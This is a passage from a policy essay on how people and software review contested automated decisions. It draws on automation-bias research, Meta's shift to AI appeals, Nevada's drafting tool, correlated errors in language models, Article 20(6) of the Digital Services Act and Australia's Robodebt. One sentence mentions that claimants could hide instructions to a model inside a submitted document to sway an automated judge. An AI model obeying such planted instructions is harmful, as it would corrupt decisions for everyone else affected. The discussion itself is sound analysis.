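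An officer who follows the program also has an excuse if the result is wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared US bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake they shared with the algorithm. Similarly, if Novak's officer wrongly restores a benefit, she must explain the overpayment, but if she wrongly confirms a stop, she can point to the score.

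Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval only when staff disagree with the system, which makes staff less likely to correct its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort. The benefits office should therefore ask for the same written reasons whether the officer agrees or disagrees with the system.

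The officer also needs information from outside the program, such as the payslips, the two addresses and access to the population register. If she sees only the score, she can only repeat the program's reasoning. Her training should include matches the office knows are wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, so that she learns to recognize convincing mistakes.

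Finally, the reviewer needs to be independent of whoever made the first decision. No officer stopped Novak's benefit, but a manager chose the matching program and may have promised savings from it. That manager should not set the reviewers' targets. According to the EDPS, many staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme approved debt notices without proper review because management rewarded them for the number issued.

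### A fresh decision or a check on the first one

A reviewer can decide the case again on all the evidence, as in merits review, or ask only whether the first decision was reasonable. All 20 people who appeal in a typical month have scores above 0.90, so an officer who asks only whether each match was reasonable will uphold all 20 matches, including the seven that are wrong.

Deciding a case again takes longer than checking whether the first decision was reasonable, and the reviewer may introduce new mistakes. A reasonableness check makes more sense for decisions with no single right answer, such as how a panel ranks grant applications, because a second opinion may be no better than the first and would favour applicants who appeal. But if an applicant shows that the panel read the wrong budget, someone should assess the correct one afresh.

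An officer who is supposed to decide a case afresh can easily end up only checking the score if she sees it first. In experiments, people worked better with an algorithm when they recorded a preliminary answer before seeing its suggestion. The office could show the officer the evidence, ask for her view, and only then reveal the score. If her view differs from the score, she has a reason to look at the case again.

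### How well people catch errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It leads people to miss problems that the system did not flag and to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. It affects experts too. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

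The strength of automation bias depends on who takes part and what they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine studies that found it hired online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job.

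People who override an algorithm do not necessarily do so in the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm. In these overrides, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than picking cases at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not the AI was biased.

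The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county gives staff on its child-protection hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family, and the staff decide which reports to investigate. For a time, database errors fed the model some wrong inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool, and compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

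Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgment, since more than half of the families with understated scores then received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The system marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those that a correct calculation would not have marked. Below that top range, they showed little sign of correcting overstated scores. This matters for appeals because most people who appeal, like the families in the wrongly marked reports, have been flagged by the system when they should not have been.

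De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the successes. Staff could open the original records, which contained the facts missing from the score, and had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might do worse. The study analyzed past events rather than an experiment, so it cannot separate the effects of these possible causes.

More recent field experiments are encouraging, but none of them tested appeals. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a US child-protection agency with 4,681 participants. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for a random selection of families, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families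 overall. The workers' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family, and they did not simply follow it. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse, but legal and practical obstacles prevented them from testing this directly.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two equally good models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the more favourable score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect could still be substantial, because the data are also compatible with a rise of one percentage point. Only about 4% of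 these applicants got in, so a rise of that size would mean about a quarter more admissions.

### When people add something to AI

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

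| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the human alone was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two would have outperformed the pair by working alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

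The averages are out of date, because AI systems have improved greatly since 2023 and now beat people at many more tasks. The results also varied widely between experiments, most of which were very unlike a working office. But designers of appeals can still use the finding that results depend on whether the person or the program has more information. An officer who has only the names and birth dates is unlikely to improve on the matcher. With Novak's payslips and the register in front of her, she has more information than the program, however accurate it is.

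### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress the discretion of staff, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. They all assume that people can spot and correct bad output. Green argues that most research contradicts this assumption, and that the rules therefore do harm. Because an officer has to sign off, governments feel safe using flawed programs that they would never let decide alone.

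The officer then takes the blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Green places the main responsibility on the police leaders who adopted the software and the companies that sold it.

Much of Green's evidence is about staff who judge a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Novak's officer has an easier task, because she can find out where Novak works without judging how good the matcher is. The child-protection trial also shows that experienced staff can work well with a risk score. Green's claim about human ability is therefore too broad for appeals that bring new facts. The claim about false security still holds, since governments have used their appeals processes to resist reform.

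The UK now relies more heavily on human review. In 2026 it largely lifted its ban on making significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but it requires safeguards that include human intervention. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, but the survey does not show how many errors those checks caught.

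One reply to Green is to redesign the review so that reviewers have more time and better information, and form a first opinion before seeing the score. Green accepts that this may help but doubts it can be enough. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Agencies also tend to buy a program because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. And no reviewer can fix a program that would be unjust even if it were accurate.

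Green's own proposal is to require proof. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish its reasons and its evidence that the planned review works, and get approval from the public or an elected body. Researchers would test the review on lay people first and then on practitioners, and the agency would monitor it afterwards. Laboratory results may not carry over to real cases, where more is at stake, so a small trial in one district would also be sensible. Requiring proof is the stronger reply, because without measurement nobody can tell whether a redesign has worked.

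*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often staff reject the system's recommendations to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. A rate of zero is a bad sign if the system makes mistakes, but a higher rate is little evidence that staff are catching them. Suppose two officers each review the same 100 matches, of which seven are wrong, and each rejects ten. One rejects all seven wrong matches and three correct ones. The other picks ten at random and on average catches fewer than one of the wrong matches. Both have the same rejection rate, so the agency needs test cases with known answers to find out which officer is catching the mistakes.

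### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose an organisation makes 10 million adverse decisions a year, people appeal 2% of them, and each review takes ten minutes.

Hours = decisions × appeal rate × minutes ÷ 60 = 10,000,000 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 33,300

If a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, the reviews require about 22 full-time posts. At €40 an hour, this costs €1.3 million, or 13 cents per original decision. The hours rise in proportion to both the appeal rate and the time allowed.

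| Appeal rate | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,300 hours (6 posts) | 25,000 hours (17 posts) | 50,000 hours (33 posts) |
| 2% | 33,300 hours (22 posts) | 100,000 hours (67 posts) | 200,000 hours (133 posts) |
| 10% | 166,700 hours (111 posts) | 500,000 hours (333 posts) | 1,000,000 hours (667 posts) |

Ten minutes would probably not be enough to review Novak's case. An officer might need five minutes to read her letter and payslips, five to search the register, ten to reach the hospital by phone and ten to write reasons. An officer with only ten minutes would be tempted to skip the search and the phone call, which are the steps that reveal the mistake.

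Organisations usually set the number of reviewers in advance, so when appeals increase, each case gets less time. If 22 reviewers receive twice as many appeals, the time for each falls from ten minutes to five. An office that writes clearer letters and accepts appeals by phone will probably receive more appeals, and unless it also hires reviewers, these improvements will make each review worse. It could have another automated system decide the simple appeals, but that system would need its own safeguards.

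Having a person check every decision would be far more expensive. At ten minutes each, checking 10 million decisions would take about 1,100 reviewers. If the 22 reviewers had to check them all, they would have 12 seconds for each.

### Which cases should reach a person without an appeal?

Since many people never appeal, an office should have an officer review some decisions before they take effect. Choosing which ones is called triage. One option is for the system to refer the cases with the highest uncertainty. The EDPS warns, however, that a system may not detect that a case is unusual, and that even when it registers high uncertainty, it may not refer the case unless developers have built a mechanism for doing so.

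The method also misses mistakes that the system scores highly. Suppose Novak's office has an officer review every match that scores between 0.90 and 0.92. In a month that might be 100 of the 400 matches, nine of them wrong. The other 300 include 19 wrong matches, including Novak's, which scored 0.93. Even an officer who caught every mistake in the reviewed matches would prevent only nine of the 28 wrongful stops. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

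A better rule also uses facts not included in the score. The office could send an officer every match with conflicting addresses, every claimant who has previously won an appeal over a false match, and every case in which the claimant would lose the whole benefit. The last group deserves attention even when the program rates the match as very likely to be correct, because a mistake could make someone lose their home.

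*AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, goes further by letting the system queue cases for a person but never reject anyone by itself. Novak's office could do this, since reviewing 400 matches a month at 30 minutes each would take 200 hours, less than two full-time posts. But because 93 of every 100 matches are correct, the officer may get used to approving them. The ICO describes the same problem in recruitment, where a manager may weigh a successful candidate's answers carefully but reject a low scorer with a click. The ICO says the first decision has meaningful human involvement and the second may not.

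The office should also check a random sample of the cases that its rule leaves out, whatever rule it chooses. If it checked 20 of the remaining 300 matches each month, it would examine 240 in a year and expect to find about 15 wrong ones. That would restore few benefits directly, but it would show how often the program is wrong when its confidence appears high. The office can't learn this from appeals or from the cases the program selects.

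## Can another automated system decide the appeal?

An office that cannot pay for enough officers may be tempted to let software handle appeals too. The software can do anything from sorting the post to making the final decision, and the more of the appeal it handles, the more Novak depends on it being right.

### Sorting, summarising, drafting and deciding

A sorting program would read Novak's letter and send it to the officer who handles disputed matches. Meta uses large language models (AI systems that read and write text) to take posts out of the queue for human review when it is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Nobody has appealed over those posts yet, but an appeals office could sort its cases the same way. Sorting does little harm as long as every appeal still reaches a person. If the program closes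 every letter that seems to contain no new evidence, it has decided those appeals, even if the office calls this sorting.

Summarising is riskier, because a busy officer may read only the summary. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. The association runs private tribunals for parties who agree to stay out of court, and its tool extracts the issues from both sides' submissions and writes case summaries. The parties then check whether the tool has interpreted their submissions correctly, and Novak's office would need the same safeguard.

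The AI Arbitrator also drafts the ruling, and Nevada uses a tool to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. In both cases a person has to approve the draft. When software decides an appeal, the result takes effect without anyone's approval. Meta's users say this has happened to them.

### Drafts that a person signs

In Nevada, a state employee called a referee hears unemployment appeals over Zoom. A Google system then compares the transcript with the law and relevant cases and recommends a decision, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The state planned to have an existing language model look up information in a database of the state's unemployment law and past appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

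The contract requires the system to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that reaching that level took longer than officials expected. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from every document. The agency's director said that staff had fixed both faults. An opinion column in the same publication, *Wrong answers, faster*, says that the state has since rolled out the tool and that claimants cannot opt out.

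At 90% accuracy, the tool writes 100 wrong drafts in 1,000 appeals, and only the referee can stop them from becoming rulings. The tool writes a draft in about five minutes and the referee checks it in 10 to 30, so a case takes 15 to 35 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without the tool. The tool therefore saves time mainly on long cases, where a short check is also most likely to miss something. Unlike the benefits officers in earlier examples, referees have the advantage of having heard the witnesses. Nevada could make better use of this by having each referee write down an outcome before opening the draft.

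The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator became available in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and its use is voluntary (Mayer Brown, 2025). A human arbitrator reviews its reasoning, revises its draft and signs the award. In early 2026 the tool still handled only these cases, but the association expected to expand it later that year (*AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*, 2026).

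The construction tool is easier to defend than Nevada's because the parties consent to it. Two builders can weigh a quicker ruling against the risk of a worse one, and either can refuse. An unemployed person in Nevada gets the tool the state chose. Some state legislators object to this, and Novak would too if her benefits office bought such a system.

A referee's signature does not prove that anyone reviewed the software's draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the text contains no obvious fabrications. The case record could help, and should include the referee's first view, the software's draft, the time between opening and signing it, and every change. If a referee signs 200 drafts in a row without changing a word, the software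 may be excellent, but the agency should check whether the referee is reviewing the drafts.

### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would shift more of its content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years, deploying each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. The company would also rely less on outside firms for this work. It wrote that people would keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals of disabled accounts.

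Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), from the same month, makes a stronger promise, that expert teams will handle "making the final decision" on those appeals. Someone who only writes the policy or checks a monthly sample could be said to play a key role, but making the final decision on an appeal requires somebody to decide that particular case.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). These figures do not show how many of the requests were appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also laid off thousands of people, including some who judged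 accounts and appeals.

Constantin draws on New York Times reporting to describe several users whose appeals failed. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney lost the accounts of a Juneteenth group over alleged child exploitation material, although hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition that asks Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

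In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account she had kept for 20 years. She could reach only chatbots, according to *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026). Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again, according to a CBC News report relayed by *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

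Refusals within minutes suggest that software decided the appeals alone, but these reports don't prove it, because a person who spends ten seconds on each case can be just as fast. Meta could settle the question by telling each user whether a person decided the appeal and what evidence that person opened. Instead, it replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about, which addresses the original mistakes but doesn't explain why the appeals did not correct them.

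Meta can offer quick human review under enough pressure, though Hanson waited a week and Ault never reached a person. During Brazil's presidential election in October, President Lula's campaign accused the company of restricting its reach, and the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally. Wallace reports that Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

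### What would test Meta's claim of fewer mistakes?

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations (full statement quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Nobody outside Meta can tell how good the systems are without knowing how often the humans were wrong. If staff were wrong in 5% of cases, 13% fewer mistakes would mean the systems were wrong in 4.35%, but if staff were wrong in 20%, the systems would still be wrong in 17.4%.

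The average may also hide worse results for some groups of users. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. A system could make far fewer mistakes in English and more in Amharic and still improve on average. The figure also covers enforcement in general, and appeals are harder to decide because users who appeal are more likely than others to have an unusual case or evidence that the first decision left out.

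Deciding what counts as a mistake is also difficult. Meta compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers and trained the language models partly on human reviewers' earlier appeal decisions, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). If those reviewers habitually misread a dialect, a model that copied them would score perfectly on a test based on their answers.

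A fair test would take a random sample of appeals, including appeals against account bans, and have language models decide half of them and human staff decide the rest. An independent panel would then decide every case afresh, seeing the user's evidence but not knowing whether a model or a person had decided it first. Meta would publish wrongful refusals and wrongful reinstatements separately, for each language and each kind of violation. If the error rates were 5% and 4.35%, the test would need about 16,500 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing them all would be a lot of work for the panel, but they would be a small share of the appeals Meta receives.

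The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's content decisions, could serve as a panel. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the board's co-chairs ask Meta to publish its test results and offer to assess the systems independently.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. People post hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Users cannot tell from this error rate how likely a removal is to be wrong, because it divides the mistakes by all posts, most of which Meta never removed.

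### When both stages make the same mistake

Even an accurate system can be a poor judge of appeals if it errs in the same cases as the system before it. Suppose that the first-stage program and the appeals program are each wrong with probability p. The correlation between their errors is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two programs always fail together. Solving for P(both wrong) and dividing by p gives the share of first-stage errors that survive the appeal:

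P(appeal wrong | first decision wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and independent errors, 5% of wrong decisions survive the appeal. With a correlation of 0.6, the share is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.62, or 62%. The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, if everyone affected appeals.

| Error correlation | Share of errors that survive | Wrong decisions left out of 500 |
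|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | about 168 |
| 0.6 | 62% | 310 |
| 0.9 | 90.5% | about 453 |

Better accuracy hardly helps while the two programs' errors stay highly correlated. If both error rates fall by 13%, to 4.35%, and the correlation is still 0.6, the appeal fails to correct 61.7% of the first program's errors. A much less accurate reviewer, wrong in 10% of cases but independently of the first program, would miss only 10% of them.

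A low overturn rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were right, because programs that tend to make the same mistakes also agree more often. Two programs with 5% error rates agree in 90.5% of all cases if their errors are independent, and in 96.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. A manager who chose the appeals program for its agreement with the first stage would choose the one that corrects fewer mistakes, although it would also wrongly reverse fewer correct decisions (2% instead of 5%).

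In Novak's case the correlation may be close to 1, because an appeals program that compares only names and birth dates will make the same match.

### Making the second look different

New evidence reduces the correlation most. If the appeals program reads Novak's payslips, detects the two addresses and can query the population register, it has facts that the matcher never had. The office should also withhold the 0.93 score until the program has produced a result, for the same reason that it withholds the score from an officer.

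Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (This is a different measure from the correlation of 0.6 above.) Models from the same provider had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. As models improve, their remaining errors may overlap more. Nevada's tool has a related weakness because it looks up past appeals. If referees used to misread a rule, the tool may retrieve their rulings as support for the same misreading.

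The legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren proposed giving the second system a different aim from the first. In *Contesting Algorithms* (2020), she argues that platforms' filters usually optimise a single goal, such as removing material that infringes copyright, and neglect other values, such as free speech and fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. She proposes a public AI system, trained to represent those values, that would challenge the platform's removals. She wants the two systems to conflict because this would make the choice between values public and give society some influence over it.

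Novak's office could build a modest version, a program that only looks for reasons why two matched records might belong to different people. It would search for conflicting addresses, overlapping shifts and earlier false matches, and an officer would review any case where it found any. Developers would have to keep it from flagging every match, perhaps by scoring it on the share of its flags that officers accept. A department other than the one that bought the matcher should run it, since a manager who wants savings could quietly weaken it.

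Human auditors can measure the correlation by investigating a random sample of decisions. Suppose they investigate 1,000 automated decisions that the appeals program has also reviewed, and find that 50 were wrong at the first stage and that the program upheld 31 of those. The survival rate is 62%, and if the program's overall error rate is also 5%, the correlation is (0.62 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 0.6. The auditors need to gather facts for themselves, for example by calling the hospital, because they may miss the same errors if they only read the file that both programs read.

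### Experiments with language models as judges

Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran show how language models handle legal disputes when the facts are settled. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. An earlier study had given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction. The model's decisions followed precedent and were little affected by sympathy, while the judges' decisions were swayed by sympathy and little affected by precedent. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used the newer GPT-5 and a dispute about which state's law should govern a road accident. The model chose the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges had done so about half the time.

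This consistency would clearly improve many benefit appeals, because two claimants with the same payslips should get the same answer even if only one of them writes a moving letter. Consistency is less welcome when the rule is flawed, as with the bank that counted parental leave as a career break. A judge who departs from a rule may be careless, or may have seen that the rule produces an absurd result in that case, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

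The experiments also leave out the hardest part of Novak's appeal. Posner and Saran wrote the facts into the prompt, whereas her appeal depends on finding out whether two records describe the same woman. Current models can do some of this if the office lets them search its databases. A trial with real appeals and independently checked answers could test whether they would do it better than officers. Nevada's tests on old appeals are closer to such a trial than the laboratory cases are, but state workers judged the accuracy of the results.

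### Should software decide appeals at all?

The strongest argument for automation is that it could give a review to people who now get no hearing. In the previous section's example, human review of 200,000 appeals cost €1.3 million a year. If software could review a case for €0.10, the same organisation could review all 10 million adverse decisions for €1 million, including the 98% that nobody appeals. Software would also be available at night and in more languages. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. An automated review may be much better than the present arrangement for someone who would otherwise wait two months, or who writes in a language that no officer reads.

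One argument against letting an automated system decide appeals is that a fault can affect everybody at once. Meta reports that in late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals. If the same software had also decided the appeals, users might have had no way to get those errors corrected. Human officers make mistakes too, but they rarely all start making the same new mistake at once.

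People may also try to manipulate an automated judge. A claimant could hide instructions to the model in a document, or submit slightly different letters until one succeeds. If the ruling is automated, no person answers Novak, which matters to anyone who values appeals as a form of respect.

The office could get much of the benefit without letting software refuse anyone, by allowing it to reverse decisions at once and sending every other appeal to an officer. Suppose 20 people appeal in a month, seven of them after a false match, and the software reverses six decisions, five of them rightly. Those five people get their money back the same day, and the officer has 14 cases left instead of 20. The one wrongful reversal costs the city €620 a month until it is found in an audit. Platforms would need to be more careful, because wrongly restoring a fraudster's account can harm other users.

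### The limit in Article 20(6)

EU law restricts automated appeals on online platforms. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, bars platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means" and requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The rule applies to the platform's internal complaint system, so software may still make the first decision alone, and may also sort and summarise complaints and draft replies.

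How much a person must do is less clear. The better reading is that someone has to consider each complaint and be able to change the result. A platform could argue that one qualified employee who monitors thousands of automated rulings is supervising them, but if that employee never considers the individual complaint, the decision seems to rest on automated means alone. As worded, the rule also covers decisions in the user's favour, so a platform that wanted software to reverse its mistakes instantly would still need to involve a person. It could reduce the resulting delay by looking for similar mistakes before anyone complains.

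Hanson runs her business from Portugal, so the rule should protect her. If software alone rejected her complaint, Meta broke Article 20(6). Article 20(5) also requires platforms to give reasons and to tell users that they can take the dispute to an independent settlement body. A reply that said only that she could not request another review would not meet those requirements either. Ault, in Toronto, cannot rely on either provision. Novak cannot rely on them either, because a benefits office is not an online platform. She would have to rely on the right to human intervention in the GDPR or in the statute that authorised the program.

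## How have public agencies handled challenges to automated decisions?

Agencies in Australia, Michigan and Britain have stopped payments or demanded money on evidence as weak as the match against Novak. Two other government systems, E-Verify and the EU Settlement Scheme, gave people a chance to respond before a result became final. American employers use E-Verify to check whether new staff are allowed to work, and EU citizens used the Settlement Scheme to keep their right to live in the UK after Brexit.

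| System | What it decided | Who had to prove what | What happened to challenges | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2020 | That someone owed money for past benefits | Recipients had to prove what they earned each fortnight, years later | Hundreds won at a tribunal | None until cases reached the courts |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | That someone had claimed unemployment benefit fraudulently | Claimants had to answer a questionnaire that many never saw | Most appeals succeeded, but many people missed the deadline | Automated findings ended in 2015 |
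| Child benefit checks, UK, from 2025 | Which parents had probably moved abroad | Parents had to prove that they lived in the UK | Most kept the benefit | Redesign within months |
| E-Verify, US | Whether official records confirm a right to work | Workers have to correct a mismatch | Some succeed, and others never hear of the mismatch | Direct emails to workers |
| EU Settlement Scheme, UK | Whether official records show enough years of residence | Applicants had to fill gaps in the records | Applicants could add documents, and later appeal | Automatic extensions after a court ruling |

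### How Robodebt invented debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone without work in June gets help that month. But the tax office had only employers' totals, usually for a whole year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these totals with the earnings recipients had declared and asked them to explain any difference. If they gave no satisfactory explanation, the program divided the total evenly over the period the employer had reported.

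Suppose a man works for 10 fortnights at A$2,600, loses his job, and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other 16. He declares everything correctly. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program spreads over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, he appears to have received A$425 too much in each fortnight without work:

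16 × 0.50 × (1,000 − 150) = A$6,800

In fact he owes nothing. The scheme also added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the demand to A$7,480. Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so the false debts fell on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. As in Novak's case, the payroll figure was accurate but did not support the agency's conclusion.

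Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and recipients had to disprove debts themselves. According to the official inquiry's account, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

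Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. Some people who did respond confirmed online that their annual total was right, without being warned that the program would then average it.

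Recipients had 28 days after a debt notice to agree to a repayment plan. After that, the department automatically withheld part of their benefits, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department could also take tax refunds and savings from people who no longer received benefits.

### Why 431 rulings did not stop it

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Its president, Kyrou (2024), reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions, but it did not attend and left two of the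 questions unanswered. After the ruling, the department decided it had no grounds to appeal but continued to average other people's earnings.

It could do this because first-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal would usually have led to a published ruling, but the department never appealed. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department did not mention its defeats to other applicants or to the tribunal members who heard later cases. Nobody told the department's secretary, who had a legal duty to take account of the tribunal's decisions. The official who ran internal reviews admitted never having read the 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

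Losing one case at a time cost the department very little. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or roughly 880 people for every unfavourable ruling. Litigation in open court ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and a class action followed. In June 2026 a court approved another settlement, which took the total cost above A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)).

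The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a ban on collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. It also recommended that agencies tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the report's recommendations, at least in principle.

A new tribunal that opened in October 2024 must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic faults. The tribunal can order an agency to attend a hearing, and a panel of senior members can issue guidance that other members have to consider. Kyrou believes a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

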